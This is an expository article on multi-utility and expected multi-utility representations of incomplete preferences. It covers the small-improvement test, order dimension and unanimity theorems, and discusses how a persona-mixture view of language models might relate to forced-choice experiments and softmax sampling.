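# Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences and the persona-mixture reading of language models

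## Preferences, missing preferences and choices by language models

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Standard decision theory assumes that this never happens. Economists who drop the assumption often use a multi-utility representation, which describes the agent with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent finds x at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set ranks x at least as high as y. This representation may have a new application in large language models. Researchers often describe these models as simulating many characters, and characters who want different things are rather like utility functions that rank options differently. It is much less clear whether a language model therefore has incomplete preferences, partly because a model told to pick an option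 will nearly always pick one.

### Comparing two options

Formal treatments usually start from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when x is at least as good as y in the agent's own estimation. For any two options there are two separate facts to settle, whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x, which leaves these possibilities:

- Only x ≽ y holds. The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y.
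- Only y ≽ x holds. The agent strictly prefers y to x.
- Both hold. The agent is indifferent, written x ∼ y.
- Neither holds. The options are incomparable for this agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference and indifference this way. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so no two options are incomparable.

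Theories that drop completeness usually keep two milder conditions, reflexivity and transitivity. Reflexivity means that every option is at least as good as itself, and transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a preorder. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, use "preference relation" to mean any preorder, complete or not. If a preorder is complete, it ranks all the options in a single order, possibly with ties. Otherwise, it leaves at least two options unranked relative to each other.

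A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number and is indifferent between outcomes with the same number. No single utility function can therefore describe an agent with incomparable options, since any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. Much of the theory concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. For example, a lottery might pay $100 with probability 0.5, $300 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.2. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

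John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who axiomatized expected utility in the 1940s, assumed completeness but conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can state neither a preference nor indifference between two options. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, illustrate the difficulty with two medical treatments. One offers 20 more years of life at 70% quality, and the other offers 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5 quality-adjusted years, but a patient need not accept that rate of exchange between length and quality, and may have no other rate to use instead.

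Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) turned this doubt into a research programme by developing a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents who cannot compare everything. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, partly because real people violate it, as they do the others, but also because he found it hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, reverse that preference when the odds are reversed, and still be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the two balance. Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers now agree, because they think rationality constrains the judgments an agent holds but does not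 require a judgment on every question. Most decision theorists still require something weaker than completeness, that the gaps can be filled without violating transitivity or any other rational requirement.

### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse from the outside, because in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist and neither career seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, a small raise in the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better, but to many people it still doesn't seem better.

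Let A+ be a sweetened version of A, improved just enough that the agent clearly prefers it to A. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B by transitivity. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the strict preference for A+. So A+ ≻ B. An agent who lacks a preference between A and B, and still lacks one between A+ and B, is therefore not indifferent between A and B.

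Philosophers dispute what the argument establishes about value. Some hold that the careers have an ordinary ranking that nobody is in a position to know. Others hold that it is indeterminate which ranking is correct. Ruth Chang, who named the argument, holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. These disputes matter less when the subject is what an agent prefers. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, states the test in terms of preferences and applies the idea to AI systems. Wang also warns that having several objectives does not guarantee incomparability. A shopper may care about both apples and oranges and still be exactly indifferent between two baskets.

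Coarse perception is a more practical difficulty. Suppose an agent has one underlying scale but registers only differences larger than 1. If A sits at 4, B at 4.6 and A+ at 5.2, the agent notices that A+ is better than A but sees no difference between B and either of them. So an agent can pass the test for incomparability without having two conflicting standards of value. Ok and Tserenjigmid trace preferences of this sort to the psychologist Duncan Luce and treat them as incomplete preorders in their own right.

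The conflict of standards is what the persona idea would supply. Take two characters with these utilities:

| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Persona 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A could be Raz's legal career, A+ the same career with better pay, and B a career playing the clarinet. Both personas rank A+ above A, but Persona 1 ranks B below both and Persona 2 ranks B above both. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another exactly when both personas do. This agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B, and still has none when A is improved to A+. Each persona has complete preferences, which are one consistent way to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences.

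### How a language model answers a forced choice

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step then selects the next token. To get a choice from a model, experimenters typically pose a forced choice, a question that permits only the listed answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied twelve models this way in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In their example, the model must answer with a single letter to choose between investment portfolio A, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%.

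The rule that converts scores into probabilities is the softmax. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Suppose the tokens "A" and "B" have scores 6 and 4 and every other token is negligible. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" about 88% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 98%, and as the temperature approaches zero the higher score always wins. At temperature 5 it is 60%, and at very high temperatures the scores cease to matter.

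Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to a model of noisy choice familiar from economics. In that model, an agent adds to each score an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), multiplied by τ, and chooses the token with the highest total. The resulting probabilities are exactly those of the softmax. The equivalence holds for any scores, including scores that change arbitrarily from one prompt to the next, so it does not show that a language model is an agent with one utility function and some noise. Buchanan and Foster accept this, and leave it to experiments to test whether the scores are stable across menus.

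They measure "completeness" as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered, so a model that always replies "A" or "B" gets a perfect score. Such a model follows instructions, but it may not have a preference between the two options.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also distinguishes two meanings of temperature, the one an operator sets and the one a researcher estimates by fitting a softmax to observed choices. The estimate measures how closely choices follow the utilities the researcher has assumed, and it can be high when the operator's setting is low. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each token also affects the scores of later tokens, so random sampling early in the reasoning may largely determine the answer and leave the final letter almost certain.

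### Where the personas come from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict how documents continue, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum conversations. In post-training, developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining already produces something like a cast of characters. Their example is a story, partly written by a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference while he is secretly pursuing the same job. A good continuation has to fit what David wants and what Linda does not know. In this sense, a model simulates a persona when it produces text that a character with certain dispositions and preferences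 would be likely to produce. They argue that post-training strengthens and refines one such character, the Assistant persona, and that this is the one users mostly interact with. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

On the persona-mixture view, the model's probability for each answer is a weighted average of the probabilities that different personas would give, with weights that depend on the context. If Persona 1 always picks A over B, Persona 2 always picks B over A, and a prompt gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the model will choose A 60% of the time.

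### What a 60% choice could mean

If a model is asked the same question many times and picks A over B in 60% of the trials, either a persona mixture or one noisy utility (a single fixed utility function plus independent random error) could explain the figure. For example, Persona 1's utilities of 6 for A and 4 for B, with an estimated temperature of 5, also give 60%. Some researchers assume a single noisy utility before they look at the data. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) treats variation in a model's answers as sampling noise, so it fits one set of utility parameters instead of using a method that lets the parameters vary between choosers. This assumption is reasonable for summarising a model's average behaviour, but it is not evidence that only one utility is present.

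Both explanations are random utility models, in which each choice maximises a utility function drawn from a probability distribution. Independent errors change each option's utility separately, so A may rank above A+ on some trials. A switch of persona replaces the whole ranking, but every persona ranks A+ above A.

The model may also have no preference between A and B. It must still answer with a letter, and something irrelevant, such as which option the prompt lists first, could lead it to choose one option 60% of the time. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume that preferences are complete. A persona mixture could also be a case of missing preference, if the model's preferences are whatever all its personas agree on. But that is a further claim about what counts as the model's preferences,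 and the 60% choice rate does not establish it.

Reading the scores directly does not help much with a single pair, because at temperature 1 a 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores, whatever produced the gap. Comparing more than two options, a pair at a time, is more informative. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a chooser who splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, yet always takes y over z. Indifference cannot explain this, because x would have to be as good as both y and z while y is better than z. They find it more reasonable to suppose that the chooser cannot compare x with either. The two personas produce the same pattern, with B as x, A+ as y and A as z.

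But their formal criterion does not directly apply to language models. It depends only on whether the probability of a choice is zero, and the softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero. By that criterion, a model could count as indifferent between all its options, even if it picks one option over another 99% of the time. For language models, the evidence has to come from how large the probabilities are and how they change when A+ replaces A.

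## Representing an incomplete order by a set of utility functions

The two personas in the career example already form a multi-utility representation. In general, a set U of utility functions represents a preorder ≽ when, for all options x and y,

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Persona 1 assigns A, A+ and B the values 6, 7 and 4, and Persona 2 assigns them 3, 4 and 5. Both personas rank A+ at least as high as A. Persona 1 ranks B below A and A+, but Persona 2 ranks it above them, so B is incomparable with either option.

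Only each function's ranking matters here, so replacing Persona 1's 7 with 700 changes nothing. Adding a third persona to the set, one who ranks A+ first, B second and A last, would also leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

In *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015), the agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when no function ranks x below y and at least one ranks x strictly higher. If Persona 2 did not care about the lawyer's salary and valued A and A+ equally, the agent would still strictly prefer A+ to A, because Persona 1 does. But if Persona 2 ranked A+ even slightly below A, the two options would become incomparable, however strongly Persona 1 preferred A+.

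### Every preorder has a representation

Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, developed the theory for options in general, without assuming that they are lotteries. Their starting point is that every preorder has a multi-utility representation. The proof needs only functions with the values 0 and 1, and Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, give the construction in a single line. For each option z, define

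v(x, z) = 1 if x ≽ z, and 0 otherwise.

Fixing z gives one utility function over the options x, so there are as many functions as options. Two things need checking.

Suppose first that x ≽ y, and take any z. If v(y, z) = 1, then y ≽ z, so x ≽ z by transitivity and v(x, z) = 1. If v(y, z) = 0, then v(x, z) cannot be lower. Every function therefore assigns x a value at least as high as y's.

Now suppose that every function, including the function for y, ranks x at least as high as y. Since y ≽ y by reflexivity, v(y, y) = 1, so v(x, y) must also be 1. By definition, that means x ≽ y, which completes the proof.

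In the career example, the construction gives three functions:

| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function for A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Function for A+ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function for B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function for A+ ranks A+ above A, and the other two rank them equally. The functions for A and B rank B differently relative to either legal career. So this set represents the same preferences as the two personas.

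Conversely, any set of utility functions generates a preorder. Every function ranks each option at least as high as itself, and if every function ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every function ranks x at least as high as z. An agent therefore has a multi-utility representation exactly when its weak preferences are reflexive and transitive. Reflexivity is close to trivial, so finding that a language model's preferences have such a representation would show little more than that they are transitive.

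The representation does not explain why a comparison is missing. If we count small differences that an agent with coarse perception fails to notice as missing comparisons, that agent can have the same preferences over A, A+ and B as the two personas generate. The personas' utilities then represent its preferences exactly, even though it has only one standard of value.

### Continuous functions and closed preorders

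A representation theorem has more content if it restricts the utility functions. One natural restriction is continuity, which matters when options can vary by tiny amounts, as salaries and working hours do. The functions in the proof are usually not continuous, because they jump from 0 to 1 as an option becomes good enough.

A set of continuous functions can represent a preorder only if the preorder is closed, meaning that if xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to x and y, then x ≽ y. This is because every function u in the set satisfies u(xₙ) ≥ u(yₙ) for every n, so u(x) ≥ u(y) by continuity.

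For many spaces of options, closedness is also enough. V. L. Levin proved that every closed preorder on a locally compact and σ-compact Hausdorff space has a continuous multi-utility representation. Euclidean space, where a fixed number of real numbers describes each option, meets these topological conditions. Bosi and Herden (2015), in *On continuous multi-utility representations of semi-closed and closed preorders*, investigated how far the conditions could be relaxed. They found that every closed preorder on a connected space with a notion of distance has a continuous multi-utility representation exactly when the space is locally compact and has a countable basis (countably many open sets from which all the others can be built).

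Lexicographic preferences are a standard example of a preorder that is not closed. Suppose an agent cares about health first and uses money only to break ties. It prefers any gain in health to a gain of $1,000. This preference holds as the health gain shrinks toward zero, but reverses when the gain reaches zero, because the agent is then choosing between $1,000 and nothing. No set of continuous functions can represent these preferences, even though the agent can compare any two options.

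Semicontinuity is a weaker condition than continuity. An upper semicontinuous function may jump, but its value at a limit is never below the limit of the values approaching it. If the set of options weakly preferred to z is closed for every z, then every function in the 0–1 proof is upper semicontinuous and the proof works unchanged. This helps explain why Evren and Ok call the requirements "surprisingly weak", except for representations that must use finitely many functions.

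### How many functions an order needs

Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, studied finite representations, which assign each option a list of numbers, one for each function. Ok obtained them for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok later proved a similar result, which Bosi, Estevan and Raventós (2024) restate in *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities*. A preorder is near-complete if every collection of mutually incomparable options is finite. Every near-complete, upper semicontinuous preorder on a space with a countable basis has a representation by finitely many upper semicontinuous functions.

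Near-completeness is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose each option consists of bread and wine, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it has more of one good and no less of the other. The amounts of bread and wine serve as two utility functions, but infinitely many options are mutually incomparable because one can always trade a little bread for a little wine.

For a finite set of options, the least number of functions needed is the order dimension, which Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941 as the smallest number of complete rankings whose points of agreement make up the order. The career example has dimension 2, because a single function would rank A above B, rank B above A, or tie them.

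Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives an order on six elements that needs three utility functions to represent it. To picture it, suppose an agent is choosing a gift from a pen, a mug, a book and the three possible pairs of these items. The agent prefers each pair to either item in it and makes no other comparisons. So the pen is worse than the pen and mug together, but incomparable with the mug and book.

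Two functions are not enough. Since the pen and the mug-and-book pair are incomparable, some function must rank the pen strictly above that pair. Likewise, some function must rank the mug above the pen and book, and some function must rank the book above the pen and mug. No function can do two of these jobs. If one did the first two, then

u(pen) > u(mug and book) ≥ u(mug) > u(pen and book) ≥ u(pen),

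which is impossible. The other combinations fail in the same way. Candeal's three functions, with the gifts in place of the abstract elements, are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mug | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Book | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Pen and book | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pen and mug | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mug and book | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A much simpler set of three functions represents the same order. One function gives 1 to any gift that includes the pen and 0 to the rest, and the other two do the same for the mug and the book. Someone with the first function wants a pen and cares about nothing else. Candeal's first function also favours the pen, but it ranks the mug above the book and values every extra item. Knowing that an agent needs exactly three functions is therefore not enough to determine which three.

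With n items instead of three, the single items and the bundles that lack just one item form an order that needs n functions. Candeal also describes an infinite version, which no finite set of functions can represent. Dimension is also hard to calculate. An efficient algorithm can check whether two functions suffice for a finite order, but checking whether three or more suffice is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

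For infinite sets of options, order dimension can differ from the number of utilities needed to represent the order. Lexicographic preferences over health and money form a complete ranking, so their dimension is 1, but Candeal points out that no finite set of real-valued functions represents them. A preference can therefore need many functions even when all options are comparable. Because of this difference, *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022) defines dimension directly as the least number of real-valued functions in a multi-utility representation.

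### What a single function leaves out

It is often convenient to work with one function anyway. A one-way utility, or Richter–Peleg utility, gives equal values to options between which the agent is indifferent and a higher value to any option the agent strictly prefers. Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg gave conditions for its existence in 1966 and 1970, and Aumann had used the idea for lotteries in 1962. Each persona's utility function is a one-way utility for the career example, and so is their average:

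| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two personas | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The average respects the preference for A+ over A. But it gives A and B the same value, as if the agent were indifferent between them, and it ranks A+ above B, as if the agent preferred A+. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, credit the economists Mukul Majumdar and Amartya Sen with stressing the first problem in 1976. Equal values may mean either indifference or incomparability, and the function can't be used to tell which. With a full multi-utility representation, incomparable options are easy to identify because some of the functions rank them in opposite orders.

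An agent that maximizes a one-way utility still never chooses an option when it strictly prefers another available one. An arbitrary function from a multi-utility representation does not guarantee this. For example, the 0–1 function for B gives A and A+ the same value, so someone maximizing it might take the job with lower pay.

Maximizing one fixed function can also miss acceptable options. The agent strictly prefers neither A nor B, so both are acceptable when the choice is between them, and maximizing u yields both only if u(A) = u(B). Likewise, the choice between A+ and B requires u(A+) = u(B). A one-way utility cannot satisfy both equations, because it must also have u(A+) > u(A). Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a preorder has any one-way utility, then for each menu there is one whose maximizers are exactly the acceptable options, but different menus may require different functions.

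They also characterize which relations have a one-way utility. Such a relation must contain no loop of weak preferences that includes a strict preference. This matters when a researcher asks an agent to choose and allows "no preference" as an answer. If the researcher records that answer as indifference, an agent who passes the small-improvement test produces a forbidden loop: A ≽ B, B ≽ A+ and A+ ≻ A. No one-way utility fits these answers, and neither does any multi-utility representation, because the relation is not transitive. If the researcher instead records "no preference" as incomparability, the same answers form an ordinary preorder.

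For countably many options, the only requirement is that there are no such loops. This covers any options that a prompt can describe, since there are only countably many finite texts. Larger sets need a further condition, which lexicographic preferences violate. For example, let health and money each range from 0 to 1, and suppose a one-way utility u existed for an agent that puts health first. For every level of health h, the interval from u(h, 0) to u(h, 1) would have positive length, because the agent prefers more money when health is equal. Intervals for different levels of health could not overlap, because the agent prefers more health regardless of money. Each interval would therefore contain a rational number of its own, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of health and only countably many rational numbers.

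### Whose utilities are they?

If the functions in a representation are to stand for personas, they should at least look like preferences that a character could have. The 0–1 functions in the proof do not. Each assigns 1 to the options at least as good as some option z and 0 to all the others, so it treats the options within each group as equally good. In the career example, the function for B describes a person who wants to play the clarinet and does not care at all what a lawyer earns. Nothing about the agent suggests that such a person is involved, and the function is included only because the proof uses one for every option.

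One could require every function to respect all of the agent's strict preferences, as the two personas' functions do. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, characterized the preferences over lotteries that have such a representation. Alcantud and colleagues follow Evren in interpreting each function as a possible self of the agent, on the grounds that whatever this self would choose is acceptable to the agent.

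But this requirement is easy to satisfy artificially. Alcantud and colleagues show that if a preorder has even one one-way utility f, we can replace each function v in any representation with the functions v + αf, for every positive rational α. The added term breaks ties in favour of what the agent strictly prefers. When α is small enough, the term preserves the disagreements between functions that make options incomparable. Applying this method to the 0–1 functions produces "possible selves" without any new information about the agent.

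A finite set of personas may also be unable to meet the requirement. Alcantud and colleagues prove that, on a connected space of options, finitely many continuous one-way utilities can represent a preorder with some strict preferences only if the preorder is complete. In the bread and wine example, the function that counts bread has the same value when wine is added, although the agent prefers more wine. No other finite set of continuous functions would solve the problem without changing the agent's preferences.

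*Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) starts from the preferences and considers every utility function compatible with them, rather than looking for a privileged set. In the career example, these are all the functions that rank A+ at least as high as A, with any value for B. They include one that gives all three careers the same value and another that puts the clarinet a million units ahead. Aryal proves that, for a finite set of options, unanimity across all these functions recovers the original preferences. Individual utilities are then just numerical projections of the same preference structure, and there is no reason to expect a character behind each one.

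Incomplete preferences do not show that an agent contains several characters, even when no single utility function can represent them. Evidence that a language model contains personas has to come from elsewhere, such as answers to many different questions that shift together when the context changes. If the personas are known independently and each has transitive preferences, unanimity among them gives a preorder, but that preorder may not describe what the model prefers.

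## Sets of expected utilities over lotteries

For sure outcomes, only the order of the utilities matters, but for lotteries their sizes matter too. Suppose an agent can choose either A, the legal career, or a lottery that gives A+ with probability p and B otherwise. Persona 1 values the lottery at 7p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3p, which is at least 6, the value of A, when p is at least 2/3. Persona 2 values it at 4p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − p, which is always more than 3, the value of A. So both personas find the lottery at least as good as A exactly when p is at least 2/3. For any lower p they disagree, and an agent who follows only their unanimous judgments has no preference. If Persona 1 valued A+ at 700 instead of 7, a probability of 0.003 would be high enough, even though Persona 1 would still rank the careers in the same order.

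The two utility functions form an expected multi-utility representation of this agent's preferences. If u(x) stands for the expected utility of a lottery x, such a representation is a set U of functions for which

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The formula is the same as when outcomes are certain, but the value of a lottery has to be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The 0–1 functions that represent any preorder generally break this rule, so preferences over lotteries have to satisfy more than reflexivity and transitivity to be represented this way.

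### Independence and continuity

Independence concerns mixtures of lotteries. The mixture αx + (1 − α)z gives lottery x with probability α and lottery z otherwise. The axiom requires that, for all lotteries x, y and z and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

x ≽ y if and only if αx + (1 − α)z ≽ αy + (1 − α)z.

Suppose an agent chooses between x and y before a coin toss. Heads gives the outcome it chose, and tails gives z either way. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so the agent should choose as if there were no coin. Likewise, if the agent cannot compare x with y, it cannot compare a 50% chance of x with a 50% chance of y when the other 50% is the same.

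The axiom is much less plausible for other kinds of mixtures. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's preferences over mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it. Ingredients in the same cup affect each other's taste, whereas only one outcome of a lottery happens.

Continuity requires that, for any four lotteries x, y, z and w, the values of α at which αx + (1 − α)y ≽ αz + (1 − α)w form a closed set. A weak preference that holds at a sequence of values of α therefore also holds at their limit. In the career example, the agent prefers the lottery to A at every p above 2/3, so it must weakly prefer the lottery at 2/3 as well. Lexicographic preferences that put the chance of good health before money violate continuity, just as lexicographic preferences over sure outcomes fail to be closed.

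### Aumann's single utility

Aumann's 1962 theory assumes less than this continuity condition. As McCarthy and colleagues explain, given independence, continuity is equivalent to the simpler condition that if every mixture of x and y with some chance of x is strictly better than z, then y is at least as good as z. Aumann regarded this as too strong and required only that z not be strictly better than y. Under his condition, an agent could prefer the lottery to A at every p above 2/3 and have no preference at 2/3 itself.

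Aumann looked for only a single function whose expected value is a one-way utility for lotteries. The average of the two personas is one such function. It values A at 4.5 and the lottery at 5.5p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 + p, so it ranks the lottery above A whenever p is positive. The agent prefers the lottery only when p is at least 2/3, and the average alone does not show this threshold.

Some later writers, such as Aryal, credit Aumann with showing that sets of expected utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries. According to McCarthy and colleagues, von Neumann and Morgenstern had already envisioned a representation by several utilities but did not develop it, and perhaps the earliest explicit example in decision theory is Truman Bewley's 1986 work on a single agent with incomplete beliefs.

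In 1964, Aumann published a correction to his paper, reporting that Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. A second corrigendum, published in 2019, addressed an error that the Econometric Society describes as minor on its *Online Comments* page.

### The unanimity theorem

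Shapley and Baucells (1998), in *Multiperson Utility*, completed the characterization for finitely many outcomes by showing that preferences over lotteries have an expected multi-utility representation exactly when they form a preorder that satisfies independence and continuity. The published version, Baucells and Shapley's *Multiperson utility* (2008), allows both individuals and coalitions to have incomplete preferences and studies how the preferences of coalitions combine.

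Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001; journal version 2004) extended the theorem to infinitely many outcomes in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They assume that the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from $0 to $1 million. They also need a stronger form of continuity: the preorder on lotteries must be closed, where a sequence of lotteries converges if the expected value of every continuous function converges. The utilities in the resulting set are continuous.

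*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) describes the usual interpretation, in which a single person is unsure about their future tastes or attitudes to risk. The theorem applies equally to a committee that acts only when all its members agree, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either interpretation.

### Why the axioms produce utilities

The proof for finitely many outcomes is geometric. A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, so subtracting one lottery from another gives a list of changes that add up to zero. Independence implies that the preference between two lotteries depends only on these changes.

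To see this, suppose that x ≽ y, and that x′ and y′ are two other lotteries with x′ − y′ = x − y. Mixing both sides of the first preference equally with y′ gives

½x + ½y′ ≽ ½y + ½y′.

Since x + y′ = x′ + y, the left side equals ½x′ + ½y. Therefore ½x′ + ½y ≽ ½y′ + ½y. By independence, we can remove the common ½y, so x′ ≽ y′.

The size of the change doesn't matter either, because mixing x and y with a common lottery shrinks the difference between them but, by independence, preserves the preference. The acceptable changes therefore form a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

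Transitivity makes the cone convex. If a lottery gives every outcome some probability, small changes in any direction produce another lottery. An agent that accepts changes d and e prefers the lottery reached by a small step in direction d to the original, and prefers the one reached by a further small step in direction e to the first. By transitivity, it accepts the two steps together. Continuity makes the cone closed, so it includes its boundary.

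Any change d that the agent does not accept lies outside the cone. Because the cone is closed and convex, there is a hyperplane (a flat surface) through the origin with d strictly on one side and the cone on the other, possibly touching it. One number for each outcome describes this hyperplane, and these numbers form a utility function that gives every acceptable change an expected utility of at least zero and gives d a negative one. The set U consists of one such function for each unacceptable change.

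For the careers, we can draw the whole cone on paper. Let a be the change in the probability of A+ and b the change in the probability of B. The probability of A then changes by −(a + b). The expected gains are:

- Persona 1: 7a + 4b − 6(a + b) = a − 2b
- Persona 2: 4a + 5b − 3(a + b) = a + 2b

Both are at least zero exactly when a ≥ 2|b|. The agent therefore accepts a change if it raises the probability of A+ by at least twice as much as it raises or lowers the probability of B. Swapping A for the lottery gives a = p and b = 1 − p, so the condition becomes p ≥ 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3, as before. When p is 1/2, the swap lies outside the cone, and Persona 1's utility separates it from the cone by giving it an expected gain of −0.5.

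Hara, Ok and Riella observe in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (2019) that every reflexive relation satisfying independence has a weaker representation, even if it is not transitive or continuous. The representation uses a family of sets of utilities, and x ≽ y when each set contains at least one function that ranks x at least as high as y. Majority rule among three personas has this form, with the three possible pairs of personas as the sets. If at least two personas favour x, every pair includes one of them. Majority preferences can be cyclic, so this representation covers agents that no unanimity rule could describe.

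### What preferences reveal about the set

Adding a constant to a utility function does not affect its comparisons between lotteries, and neither does multiplying it by a positive number. We can therefore subtract 6 from Persona 1's utilities and 3 from Persona 2's:

| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Persona 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Other operations change the set without changing the agent's preferences. If every function in U ranks x at least as high as y, then so does any average of them with positive weights, so adding that average to U leaves the preferences unchanged. The same is true of adding a limit of functions already in the set. Dubra and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem: two sets of utilities represent the same preferences exactly when, together with the constant functions, they generate the same closed convex cone. McCarthy and colleagues prove a more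 abstract version of the theorem.

This limits what we can learn about personas from preferences alone. We can rescale the utilities of any persona that strictly prefers A+ to A so that A has utility 0 and A+ has utility 1. Its preferences over lotteries then depend only on the utility of B, which is −2 for Persona 1 and 2 for Persona 2. We could add 98 more personas with values between −2 and 2, and the agent would still accept the same lotteries. We therefore cannot infer from preferences how many utilities, or how many personas, lie behind them. We also cannot infer the personas' weights, because unanimity is the same whether the context gives Persona 1 a weight of 0.6 or 0.06.

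The preferences do identify the extremes, since any finite set of functions that represents them must include one equivalent to Persona 1's and another equivalent to Persona 2's. The ranking of sure outcomes could not reveal this much. For example, a third persona that values B at 3 would rank the careers in the same order as Persona 2 but change which trades the agent accepts. To give up a 10% chance of B, the agent would then need the chance of A+ to rise by at least 30 percentage points, where 20 was enough before.

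With more outcomes, there can be many more extremes. For four outcomes, the changes in probability form a three-dimensional space, and a cone in that space can be round like an ice cream cone. No finite set of flat surfaces can form the boundary of a round cone, so the representation needs infinitely many utilities. An experimenter can approximate such preferences as closely as desired with a finite set of personas, but the number needed depends on how close the approximation must be.

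Individual members of the set may also lack properties that the agent has. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, met this problem when extending the finite theorem to choices with quantum measurements as consequences. A natural requirement is that the agent's comparison of two consequences not depend on the circumstances in which they occur. The agent's preferences can satisfy this requirement even if the utilities that represent them do not. For example, suppose that one persona prefers tea when it rains and coffee when it is dry, and another has the opposite tastes. The agent prefers one drink only if both personas do, so it has no preference in either kind of weather. Its comparison of the drinks therefore doesn't depend on the weather, although each persona's does. Duarte had to impose a stronger condition directly on the utilities.

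### Utilities that respect strict preferences

At exactly p = 2/3, Persona 1 is indifferent between the lottery and A, while Persona 2 prefers the lottery. By the unanimity rule, the agent strictly prefers the lottery. Persona 1's utility function therefore fails to reflect one of the agent's strict preferences, although it reflected all of them when the only options were the three careers.

Evren shows that this problem is general. A set of continuous utilities is compact if, roughly, it is bounded and includes its own limits, so every finite set is compact. Suppose a compact set represents preferences in the sense of Dubra and colleagues, and every function in it gives higher expected utility to a lottery than to any other it is strictly preferred to. Then the preferences are either complete or contain no strict preference at all. So a finite set of personas cannot represent incomplete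 preferences over lotteries in this way unless some persona is indifferent between two lotteries when the agent strictly prefers one of them, or the agent has no strict preferences.

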